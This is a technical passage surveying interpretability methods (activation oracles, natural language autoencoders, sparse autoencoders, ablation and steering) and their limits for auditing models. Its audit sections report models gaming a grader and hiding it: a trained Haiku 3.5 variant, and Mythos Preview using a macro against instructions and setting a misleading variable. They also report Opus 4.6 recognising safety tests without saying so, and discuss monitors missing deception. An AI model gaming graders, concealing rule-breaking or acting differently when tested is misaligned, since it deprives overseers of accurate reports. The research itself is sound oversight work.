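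An oracle's stated confidence also gives no useful warning when its answer is wrong. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) had four oracles name secret words and then rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The oracle for Gemma-2-9B answered "100" almost every time, though only 22% of its answers were right. Across the four oracles, stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.40 and 0.53, so it could not separate right answers from wrong ones.

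It worked much better to ask the same question 20 times and count how often the most common answer appeared, which gave an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.89. Scoring each of the 20 possible words directly was better still. Direct scoring also raised accuracy on Qwen3.6-27B from 23% to 53%, because many of the wrong free-text answers had been generic words, such as "secret" or "password", that left out information the oracle had extracted.

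An auditor looking for an unknown objective has no list of candidates to score, so must rely on free text. Torrielli and colleagues cite earlier work on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

### Natural language autoencoders

Much of an oracle's training depends on questions with known answers, and a question can itself suggest an answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) presents a method that needs no questions. It is based on the idea that if a description captures what is in a vector, it should be possible to rebuild the vector from the description alone.

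A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both copies of the target model. The first is the activation verbaliser. Its prompt asks for a description and contains a placeholder token, and the software replaces that token's embedding with the activation vector h. The verbaliser writes a description, z, that is a few short paragraphs long. The second model is the reconstructor, which stops at the layer that h came from. It processes z, and a learned linear map with an offset turns the reconstructor's vector at the last token into an estimate of h, written ĥ(z).

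The two models train together to make the average squared error small:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ(z)‖².

Researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained, 1 − L/V, where L is the reconstructor's error and V is the error from always guessing the average vector. Suppose the only vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and its squared distance from each is 0.5, so V = 0.5. If the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.3) for the first and (0.3, 0.8) for the second, each error is 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.13, so L = 0.13 and the fraction explained is 1 − 0.13/0.5 = 0.74.

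Before training, the verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never processed a vector from a later layer in place of an embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise what a language model would represent internally as it predicts the next words. They then train the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the vectors, and the reconstructor to produce the vectors from the summaries. Claude sees only the text, so its summaries are educated guesses about the vectors. The warm start typically brings the variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4.

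The rest of the training uses reinforcement learning. In the open-model versions, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each vector, and a description earns a higher reward the more closely the reconstructor can recreate the original vector from it. If four descriptions lead to errors of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, training makes the first two more likely and the last two less likely. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions, and a penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing from drifting too far from its starting style. The finished autoencoders explained 60% to 80% of the variance.

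The reward does not require the text to be true or even readable. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the score kept rising. The researchers checked whether the finished pairs had developed a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so they seem to depend mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

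The descriptions nevertheless contain many false claims. For a passage about Korean history, one description cited a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims were more often true when they concerned a text's theme rather than its details, and when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens rather than appearing once. Deleting a true claim usually worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to determine whether any single claim was true.

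### From a rabbit to a mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested one description by editing it. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the description of the model's vector already mentioned a rabbit, the natural rhyme for the next line. In the description, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions into vectors, and added the difference to the model's own vector at the line break. One of the new completions was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

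The edit succeeded about half the time, and some of the other completions were incoherent. Replacing the vector outright with the reconstruction from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6 but worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an autoencoder at the layer where earlier research had found the rhyme plan. The choice of layer may therefore explain some of the failures.

The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the added vector might simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked the model for an odd number but revealed in its instructions that even numbers would earn a reward, and it usually gave an even one. They then changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and built a vector from the difference. Adding this vector produced more odd numbers than adding a random one, even though the edit never mentioned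 an odd number as the answer. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the method before it released Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case where the model answered in Russian, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the answer began, and before the prompt mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced the vodka with champagne. The descriptions led them to suspect something nobody had thought to test, that the training data contained prompts translated into English alongside answers left in the original language. The evidence for this came later, when they found such data.

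They also looked for signs that the model recognised a safety test without saying so. For each conversation, they sampled 50 tokens from the model's responses and flagged the conversation if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. This method flagged more than 5% of conversations in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never mentioned being tested. It also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations.

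Rates near 5% deserve caution because the method has 50 chances to flag each conversation. If one description in a thousand wrongly referred to a test, and the errors were independent, the method would flag 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5% of conversations by mistake. Changes in the rate are better evidence. The rate rose when the researchers steered the model towards treating the conversation as a test, fell when they steered it the other way, and fell or stayed level when they made the prompts more realistic.

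The method also missed some clear cases. In a test that gave the model an opportunity for blackmail, suspicion of being tested appeared more often in the model's own output than in the descriptions. Even the descriptions of tokens right next to the model's statements of suspicion didn't mention a test.

Nobody can observe directly whether a model has recognised a test, so Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning this in its reasoning. The sign served as a label, which they tried to predict from earlier activation vectors on four benchmarks. The best versions of the linear probe, the Jacobian lens and the activation oracle had median AUROCs of 0.66, 0.72 and 0.63 respectively. No method was reliable on all four benchmarks. The researchers did not test natural language autoencoders, which could well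 face the same difficulty.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also audited a model whose behavior had a known cause. Researchers had trained this version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. The model had learned about these flaws from documents describing an invented academic study. An AI agent that could only chat with the model and read descriptions of its vectors sometimes identified this root cause. Earlier tools had not reliably allowed this without access to the training data.

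The verbaliser in that test began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights also contained the invented study. Some of what it wrote may have come from those weights rather than from the vector. An auditor can use the clue either way, but the result is weaker evidence that the verbaliser read the vector correctly.

### False descriptions that rebuild the vector

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can let the reconstructor recover most of a vector without being true. The description can contain enough information to pick out the vector and still be wrong about what the vector represents. Similarly, a library's shelf mark identifies one book without describing its plot.

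An experiment with Qwen2.5-7B supports them. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Zhang and Turner varied only the descriptions used in the warm start. In one version, every description included a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. Reinforcement learning removed that sentence within 100 steps, probably because it took up space without carrying information about the vector.

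In another version, they told Claude to write statements that were related to the text but false. Afterwards, they had a newer Claude model judge whether the verbaliser's claims were plausible, meaning true of the text:

| Warm start | Variance explained, before and after reinforcement learning | Plausible claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guesses | 0.61 → 0.70 | 21% → 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.33 → 0.68 | 0.08% → 0.7% |

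The autoencoder that started from false statements ended up almost as good at reconstruction as the ordinary one, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible.

False descriptions could still help the reconstructor in at least two ways. First, they nearly always quoted the last token correctly, and that may be most of the information needed for reconstruction. An autoencoder trained only on the paragraph about the last token explained 0.67 of the variance. Second, false claims can be informative if they are consistently false. If the verbaliser always writes "Portuguese" when a text is about Latin America, the reconstructor can learn the substitution.

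A high score is therefore evidence that a description as a whole carries information about the vector, but not that any particular claim in it is true. Raising the score doesn't necessarily improve the claims. In the ordinary version, the share of plausible claims fell by almost two thirds while the score rose. Comparisons between models also suggest this. Zhang and Turner note that Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 explained only 0.61 of the variance, less than either of theirs, but that 64% of its claims about themes were accurate, as were 28% of its claims about named people or things and 24% of its claims about details.

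Qwen2.5-7B is a small and fairly old model, and Zhang and Turner trained on a fifth as many documents as Anthropic had used for it. The 99.3% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often descriptions of a frontier model are wrong. But even one case is enough to show that a description can score well on reconstruction and still contain false claims.

Slava Chalnev, who independently invented a similar method, had reached much the same view. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* reports that his method's descriptions identified the right vector among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but that linear probes were better at classifying the same vectors. Chalnev took this accuracy mainly as a sign that the training loop worked, not that the descriptions were good.

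Later papers look for better tests. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim separately. It also compares the reconstructor trained with the verbaliser to an independent one that could not have learned the verbaliser's habits. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) scores usefulness, false claims and writing quality separately. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether descriptions reveal facts that a model probably represents but doesn't normally state, such as the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English.

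### Putting a difference into words

Vector arithmetic offers another check with known answers. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) revisits the word analogies of 2013. The team recorded activation vectors for words such as "king", "man" and "woman", computed "king" minus "man" plus "woman", and gave the result to a verbaliser. The verbalisers came from the autoencoders Anthropic released for four open models and were trained only on single, unmodified vectors.

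With vectors from the position of the word itself, 80–87% of the descriptions named the target ("queen", in this example), depending on the model. The subtracted word almost never appeared. Descriptions that mentioned neither of the added words named the target even more often, 91–95% of the time, which suggests that "queen" didn't appear just because a description mentioned "woman" and then drifted to a related word. When the vector for the third word ("woman") had never produced the target by itself, 77–82% of descriptions still named it.

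This is good evidence that the verbalisers respond to directions in the vector, including their signs. But the word at a position is probably the easiest thing to read from that position's vector. Zhang and Turner's false descriptions were also right about the last token but wrong about almost everything else.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues then applied the method to models altered to hide a secret word. They ran the same neutral prompt through the altered model and the original, subtracted the original's vector from the altered model's, and had a verbaliser describe the difference. The secret word appeared in the descriptions for most of the altered models. It appeared most reliably at positions before the user's message begins. The vectors there are the same whatever the user writes, so an auditor wouldn't need to find the right question. A few of the successes are weak evidence, because "book",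 and to a lesser extent "song", appeared in the descriptions for almost every model.

Further training on differences, with a bonus for naming the target word, helped Qwen2.5-7B much more than Gemma-3-12B. On secret words left out of this training, the share of descriptions that named the word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen and from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma. In most cases, Qwen's descriptions of one model named another model's secret word less than 2% of the time, so the verbaliser had not simply learned to list likely words.

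The method was weaker when the change was a broad habit, such as giving risky financial advice. An AI agent used the descriptions to work out what three such models had learned, and its conclusions received an average grade of 2.67 on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.18 with an activation oracle, 3.55 with the activation difference lens, which combines the logit lens with steering and needs no training, and 1.80 when the agent could only question the models. The descriptions usually opened by naming a genre, such as a blog article, and mentioned the financial content only in passing, so the agent often mistook the genre for the main finding.

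### Cost and use in audits

The computation required also limits where these descriptions can help. Each one takes about 500 tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Anthropic has used the method to audit Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before their release. In one training transcript, Mythos Preview used a macro against instructions and set a variable to indicate that it had not. The descriptions suggested that it meant this variable to mislead whoever graded the work, although its written output never mentioned a grader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plan to check in future audits whether models recognize tests without saying so. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes rather than individual claims, and using other methods to test the hypotheses they raise.

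## Why do features, capabilities and activations not match one to one?

In real models, features don't match activations one to one, nor do capabilities match features one to one. If they did, someone who found the activation for deception could watch it, or remove it and be sure that the model could no longer deceive anyone. People often confuse the different ways the matching fails.

### Four mismatches

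A feature can be spread over many activations. The direction for Arabic script mentioned earlier, for example, draws noticeably on 27 neurons.

An activation can also serve many features. OpenAI had labelled neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL "possibly monosemantic". In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues grouped the texts that strongly activate this neuron and had a language model describe each group. The descriptions included quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and the words "a" and "an" before a noun.

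A capability can draw on many features. GPT-2 small can usually complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It gets about 80% of such sentences right, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). To do so, it seems to find the two names, detect which one is repeated and predict the other, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains. The model therefore has to represent at least which names occur, which one occurs twice and where each one stands. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, explained this behaviour with 26 attention heads, the parallel units that make up attention blocks, in seven classes. (Heads are components, so 26 is not a count of features.)

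Finally, a feature can plausibly serve many capabilities, but this is harder to document because most experiments test one capability at a time. The closest example is in *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024), which found a direction in Google's Gemma 2 2B that tracks the word "short". Removing it made the model much less likely to say that the word starts with S. The model presumably also uses this direction when the meaning of "short" matters, but the paper tested only spelling.

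### One vector, several readings

Even a complete list of a model's features would not always settle which of them are present. Suppose a layer with two coordinates stores "blue" along (1, 0), "square" along (0, 1) and "blue square" along (1, 1)/√2. The layer produces the vector (1, 1). All of these readings fit it exactly:

| Strength of "blue" | Strength of "square" | Strength of "blue square" | Active features | Total strength |
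|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | √2 | 1 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 3 | 1.71 |

The vector alone does not show which description is better. The model's later layers cannot distinguish the descriptions either, since they receive the same two numbers in every case. The better description depends on how the rest of the model uses those numbers. If one part reads colour and another reads shape, the first row is better.

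More vectors would help a little. If "blue" and "square" vary independently, vectors like (1, 0.3) and (0.4, 1) should turn up, whereas a single "blue square" feature always gives two equal coordinates. But this is evidence about which properties occur together in the inputs, which may not matter to the model's computation.

A researcher who prefers as few active features as possible will choose "blue square" alone. This preference is an assumption with some support, because superposition only works if few features are active at once. But a model's features can be rare on average without every vector being made from the fewest features possible.

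### How a sparse autoencoder works

Sparse autoencoders are the main attempt to undo the mixing, and they build this preference into training. A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions, usually many more than the layer has coordinates, and rewrites each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. People often call the dictionary's entries "features", but this assumes the method has worked, so "entries" is safer.

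For an activation vector x, the autoencoder computes

f = ReLU(Ex + b), x̂ = Df + c.

The list f holds one strength per entry. Each column of the matrix D is the direction of one entry, and x̂ is the rebuilt vector. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make this loss small, on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active entries. The researcher chooses λ to set how much the penalty counts. The directions must have length 1, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty just by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

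For the vector (1, 1) and λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 using "blue" and "square", and 0.1 × 1.41 = 0.141 using "blue square". Both reconstruct the vector exactly, so "blue square" has the lower loss. The penalty also makes the strengths too small. Reducing the strength of "blue square" from 1.41 to 1.36 lowers the loss slightly further, because the penalty falls by more than the reconstruction error rises. A popular variant called TopK avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest strengths for each vector.

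The researcher also has to choose the size of the dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 small, where the residual stream has 768 coordinates. Four of them show the pattern:

| Entries in the dictionary | Entries active per token | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35 | 2.72 |
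| 6,144 | 44 | 1.63 |
| 49,152 | 42 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 44 | 1.14 |

Each increase in size lowered the error, so the error doesn't reveal a natural size at which to stop.

### Splitting, and why no size is right

Larger dictionaries often divide an entry into several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found an entry for base64, a way of writing any file as plain text. In a larger dictionary, that entry split into three: one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text characters. Chanin and colleagues found separate entries for tokens that start with a capital L and tokens that start with a lowercase l.

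This kind of splitting does little harm, since a researcher can recognise both entries and add them up. But it means that researchers can only count a layer's features relative to a particular dictionary.

Leask and colleagues tested whether a large enough dictionary would be canonical, meaning unique, complete and made of parts that don't divide further. They first added entries from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. If an entry improved the reconstruction, it contained information that the smaller dictionary lacked. Of the 1,536 entries in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the 768-entry dictionary, including an entry for the phrase "make sure". Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete as well as coarse.

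Large dictionaries can instead merge separate features into one entry. Given three colours and three shapes, a six-entry dictionary with one entry per colour and one per shape uses two entries to represent a blue square. A nine-entry dictionary with one entry per combination uses only one. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the larger dictionary, although it contains no new information.

Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a large dictionary to test whether real entries were combinations. The second autoencoder represented each direction using about four of its own 2,304 entries. It split the direction for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right original out of five 73% of the time, compared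 with 20% for guessing.

This is good evidence that the large dictionary's entries can be divided, but weaker evidence that the model divides them. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance, and its training favored sparse solutions. A model could use "Einstein" as a single unit whose direction lies near those of scientists and Germans, just as (1, 1) can be one feature or two. However, the parts closely resembled entries in smaller dictionaries trained directly on activations, so they are not just products of the second round of training. The experiments show that dictionaries of different sizes break activations down differently, but they give no way to tell which dictionary is right for a given model. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and using whichever suits the task.

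### Absorption

Absorption is more dangerous than splitting because it leaves gaps that are hard to notice. It happens when one feature always comes with another. For example, the word "short" starts with S, so the feature for "short" always appears with the feature for "starts with S". If "starts with S" is (1, 0) and "short" is (0, 1), then the word "sun" gives (1, 0) and the word "short" always gives (1, 1).

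A researcher would want the dictionary with entries (1, 0) and (0, 1), which needs both entries to rebuild "short", at a total strength of 2. Another dictionary, with entries (1, 0) and (1, 1)/√2, rebuilds "sun" with its first entry and "short" with its second alone, at a total strength of 1.41. Both dictionaries are exact, so training favours the second for its lower total strength. In that dictionary, the "starts with S" entry is active on "sun", "sea" and "stone" but not on "short".

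Chanin and colleagues produced absorption in a toy model with four features. The autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. But when one feature could occur only together with another, its entry absorbed part of the other's direction. They also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this setting.

The researchers then found this effect in Gemma 2 2B. First letters are a convenient test because the answers are easy to check. Entry 6510 seemed to detect words that start with S, but it did not activate on "short". Entry 1085, which represents "short", activated instead. Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction found by a linear probe, about a fifth of the cosine for entry 6510. But entry 1085 activated about five times as strongly on "short" as entry 6510 normally would, so it contributed a similar amount. After the researchers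 removed the "starts with S" part of entry 1085, removing the entry no longer affected spelling.

They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. Larger and sparser dictionaries had more of it. No autoencoder matched the accuracy of an ordinary linear probe. Their measure is conservative because it counts only cases where the main entry doesn't activate at all and a single other entry clearly activates in its place. The problem persists, and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) still measures absorption in its evaluation of a new design, using families of concepts as well as first letters.

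A safety monitor could miss some deception if it relies on an entry that seems to detect deception and works on nearly every example. If a particular kind of deception has its own entry, the general entry may not activate on that kind. The general entry's strongest activating examples would not reveal this, because they include only cases where the entry is active.

### Do dictionary entries have one meaning each?

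Sparse autoencoders were supposed to replace polysemantic neurons with entries that each mean one thing. The experiments in the PRISM study by Kopf and colleagues offer little evidence that many entries still have several meanings, though the claim appears in its introduction and people sometimes cite the study for it.

The method collects 1,000 texts from the top 1% of a neuron's or dictionary entry's activations, sorts them into five groups by meaning, and has a language model describe each group. If the five descriptions are alike, the neuron or entry counts as monosemantic. Neuron 3815 belongs to GPT-2 XL's MLP blocks, not a dictionary. Of the four sets Kopf and colleagues compared, the dictionary entries for Gemma scored as the most monosemantic. All five descriptions of one of these entries were about time.

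The descriptions of dictionary entries were also poor. Kopf and colleagues checked each description by generating texts that fit it and measuring whether they activated the neuron or entry more than random texts did. The best of the five descriptions had an average AUROC of 0.85 for neurons in GPT-2 XL, but only 0.57 for entries in GPT-2 small and 0.54 for entries in Gemma, where 0.5 is chance. If the descriptions don't fit, their similarity says little about how many meanings an entry has. (Even the 0.85 is flattering, because it takes the best of five attempts. The average description scored 0.65, about the same as the single descriptions from 2023.)

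Zhang and Wang (2026) provide better evidence in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, which tested whether the entries that contribute most to the total activation are as clear as the rest in more than 600 sparse autoencoders. A language model wrote an explanation of each entry, and a second model used that explanation to rank three texts by how strongly they would activate the entry. Guessing would get the order right one time in six. The ranking was right 61.8% of the time for the quarter of entries that contributed most, and 64.1% of the time for the others.

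That gap is small, and it was absent in two of the seven designs. A wrong ranking can also come from a vague explanation rather than a second meaning. But the same pattern appeared in synthetic data where Zhang and Wang knew the true concepts and needed no language model to judge. The gap matters more than its size suggests because researchers rely most on the most active entries when they explain an output. In dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 entries, the 10 most frequent typically supplied 7.8% of all activation.

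Those dominant entries were also more likely to have near-duplicates. In one dictionary for the small model Pythia-160M, an entry for "the" and an entry for possessives such as "whose" had directions with a cosine similarity of 0.74. The first was active on 316 tokens and the second on 57, but they were active together on only seven. Adding either direction made the same next word more likely by a similar amount. Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding. Someone who looked at only one entry would see only part of what writes that direction into the stream.

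### When removing a part changes nothing

It is also hard to tell which components a capability depends on. Researchers usually test a component by removing it, or by replacing its output with the output it produces on an unrelated text, and checking whether the model's answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the component may still have been involved.

The sentence about John and Mary shows why this can be wrong. Some attention heads, called "name movers", copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence, where the model needs it. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) recounts that removing these heads activates a backup head and makes other heads that normally suppress the answer suppress it less. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that two of these opposing heads accounted for 39% of the compensation after three name movers were removed.

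In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) saw something similar when they removed whole attention layers. The effect occurred even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training and so could lead it to develop backup components.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for individual heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is how much its output alone adds to the score of the correct next token. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is the other 0.3, which later parts of the model have made up.

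Some of the "repair" after a head is removed comes from rescaling, not from a backup system. If the head's output points in a similar direction to the rest of the residual stream, removing it makes the stream shorter, so the normalisation step before the output scales up what remains slightly. Suppose the correct token scores 10, the head contributes 0.5 of that, and the rescaling enlarges the rest by 2%. The score falls to 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a loss of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the number as a rough guide.

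Another source is an effect called anti-erasure. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the head's net contribution is 0.3. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3 without any other component compensating for the loss.

A simple case shows what follows for the inference from "no effect" to "not involved". Suppose component A adds 5 to the correct answer, component B adds 5 only if A has not done so, and component C does nothing. The score is 5 to begin with:

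| Removed | Score |
|---|---|
| A | 5 |
| B | 5 |
| C | 5 |
| A and B | 0 |
| A and C | 5 |

Removing one component at a time makes all three look irrelevant, even though A produces the answer. Removing A first and then testing the others separates B from C. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) applies this idea by removing a set of primary components and looking for others whose effect then grows. However, the researcher has to supply the primary set, and would leave A out if single removals were the only evidence. Testing every pair is possible in a small model (144 heads make 10,296 pairs), but there are soon too many larger groups to test.

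Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair was usually partial across ordinary text, and they point out that a few components matter far more than the rest. A head that loses 60% of a large effect to self-repair will still stand out from hundreds of heads with almost no effect. But the amount of self-repair varied a lot from token to token, and sometimes exceeded the original effect. If removing a component has no effect over a wide range of text, that is therefore fair evidence that the component is unimportant, but the same result on a single narrow task is poor evidence. The same caution applies to removing a direction, because another direction may carry the same information.

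### The argument that the whole approach "may be doomed"

The trouble with sparse autoencoders so far could be a fault of the sparsity penalty, which someone might fix. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay from the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that the fault lies deeper, in trying to split up the activations of one layer without looking at the rest of the model. The argument runs roughly like this:

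1. A layer's activations are a transformation of the input, so they inherit patterns from the data.
2. Real data contain far more patterns than a model of limited size can learn to use.
3. Some patterns in the activations therefore play no part in what the model computes.
4. Some things that do matter to the computation don't stand out in the activations, because they matter only through the way later layers read them.
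5. Sparse autoencoders, PCA and similar methods search one layer's activations for patterns and use no other information.
6. They are therefore likely to find features of the activations instead of features of the model, with no way to tell the two apart.

The following example illustrates premises 1 to 3. Suppose every input (x, y) satisfies y = x², but the model processes x and y as unrelated numbers. Its activations will still trace a parabola, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model represents the squaring relationship.

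For premise 4, the essay uses ten neurons that together approximate x². A simpler example is two neurons that together compute the absolute value of x. One outputs ReLU(x), the other outputs ReLU(−x), and the next layer uses only their sum. The inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2 give the vectors (0, 2), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (2, 0). The model uses the direction (1, 1), but the vectors vary ten times as much along (1, −1), so PCA's first component is (1, −1), which doesn't affect the sum. A sparse autoencoder with two entries would most likely return (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both methods describe the vectors well, but neither singles out the direction that the model uses.

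The step from premise 5 to the conclusion is less secure, because the "likely" in the conclusion depends on how often unused patterns crowd out used ones in real models. The essay's examples show only that this can happen. The essay also reports that a sparse autoencoder's dictionary entries depend heavily on its training texts. This fits the argument, but a dictionary trained on text without chemistry would lack entries for chemistry even if the argument were wrong.

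One reader of the essay objected that the exact breakdown of activations into features matters less than the essay implies. If a dictionary contains "red square" and "red circle" where the model uses "red", a researcher can add up the effects of both and still learn what the model does with red things. The authors replied that the same defence would work for the raw coordinates of a layer, which represent the activations perfectly. A researcher could in principle piece the model's features together from those coordinates, but doing so is the whole job. This seems a good reply to anyone who wants to reverse-engineer the model. It is less convincing against someone who only wants to know whether the model represents redness, since a list of nameable entries is far more useful for that than 768 raw numbers.

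Another objection is that researchers can test a feature by changing it during a run and checking whether the output changes as expected. This should expose patterns that the model ignores. The authors accept that this gives some evidence. But changing a direction close to the one the model uses would also have an effect, and nobody knows in advance exactly what the right effect would be.

The authors also point out a limit to the claim about combinations. If three colours and three shapes are present at once, separate entries need six active strengths and combined entries need nine, so a sparse autoencoder would learn colours and shapes separately. They argue that the sparser description, whether separate or combined, is not always the one the model uses.

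If the argument is right, the remedy is to use more information. One source is the gradient of the output, which measures how much the output changes when each activation changes slightly. For the two neurons above, the gradient is (1, 1), which is the right direction. Other methods decompose several layers together, but this is not enough by itself. If the next layer only rotates the parabola, the unused pattern appears in both layers and looks as real as before. The authors agreed, and were trying to decompose the model's weights, as the VPD method mentioned earlier does.

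One reader pointed out that someone could know every weight of a classifier that separates A from B and still not know whether it is safe, because that depends on what A and B are. To find out what A and B are, a researcher has to run the model on real inputs and look at the activations they produce.

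## Does the model use what the pattern shows?

A researcher can read a property from an activation vector even if the model doesn't use that property. Suppose a layer has two coordinates, and the later layers use only the second, making the model decline to answer when that coordinate is high. A question about an invented country gives (5, 1), and a question about a real one gives (0, 1). The direction (1, 0) separates the two questions, but the model responds to both in the same way because their second coordinates are equal.

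*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports a similar result in a real model. Researchers rewrote test questions in a way that made the model's answers worse than guessing. A linear probe trained only on the original questions still had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on the rewritten ones, so the vectors still held information that the answers no longer reflected.

To find out whether the model uses a direction, a researcher has to change the vectors during a run and see what happens to the output. Testing the direction on more text can't settle this, because the researcher is then only reading the vectors.

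### Adding, removing and transplanting

Adding a direction, or steering, replaces the activation vector h with h + αv, where v is the direction and α sets the strength. In the toy layer, adding 4 × (1, 0) to (0, 1) gives (4, 1), which has no effect on the answer. Adding 4 × (0, 1) gives (0, 5), and the model declines. (The edit that turned a rabbit into a mouse was also an addition, with a vector built from text.)

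Ablation removes a direction v from a vector h by subtracting h's component along v, which leaves h − (h · v)v. Removing (1, 0) from (5, 1) leaves (0, 1), and the answer again stays the same.

Transplanting, or activation patching, records the vectors at a layer in one run and uses them to replace the vectors at the same layer in another run. If the second run then behaves like the first, those vectors were enough to transfer the behaviour.

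| Test | If the behaviour changes | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Adding | Later layers respond to the direction | They may ignore it, or the layer, strength or context may be wrong |
| Removing | The behaviour depended on the direction, unless the removal did other damage | The model may not use it, or may have a backup |
| Transplanting | The copied vectors contain enough to produce the behaviour | The information may be at other layers or positions |

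Removal comes closest to testing whether the model uses a direction in its normal operation, but self-repair can hide the effect. Transplanting has the advantage of using vectors that the model produced itself, but it copies everything in a vector at once, so it can't show which direction mattered.

### What to compare a direction with

A strong enough push in any direction can change a model's behaviour, so researchers need to know what an arbitrary push would do. The usual control is a set of random directions of the same length. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) adds two stricter ones. The first is a difference of means computed from the same texts as the real direction, but with the labels shuffled. The second is a direction scaled so that it disturbs the model's output on unrelated text as much as the real one does.

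Raj steered four chat models on seven behaviours, including sycophancy, and the real directions clearly beat all three controls. Raj also chose each steering strength so that accuracy on three general benchmarks would fall by no more than a set amount, then tested the choice on new questions. With a limit of 3 percentage points, 72.7% of the settings still steered the model and stayed within the limit, compared with 37.5% for a limit of 1 point. Even settings that passed sometimes damaged abilities the benchmarks didn't cover.

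A direction can outperform every control and still be misnamed. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, asked four models whether a behaviour was taboo, normal or expected in a given setting, with the options labelled A, B and C in that order. They built directions from one option to another, which shifted the score towards the target option by 4.63 on average. Then they reassigned the letters, so that A meant expected, B taboo and C normal. The same directions still shifted the score towards the old letters, by 3.00, while the effect on the intended meaning was −0.33. These figures are net of the effect of random vectors.

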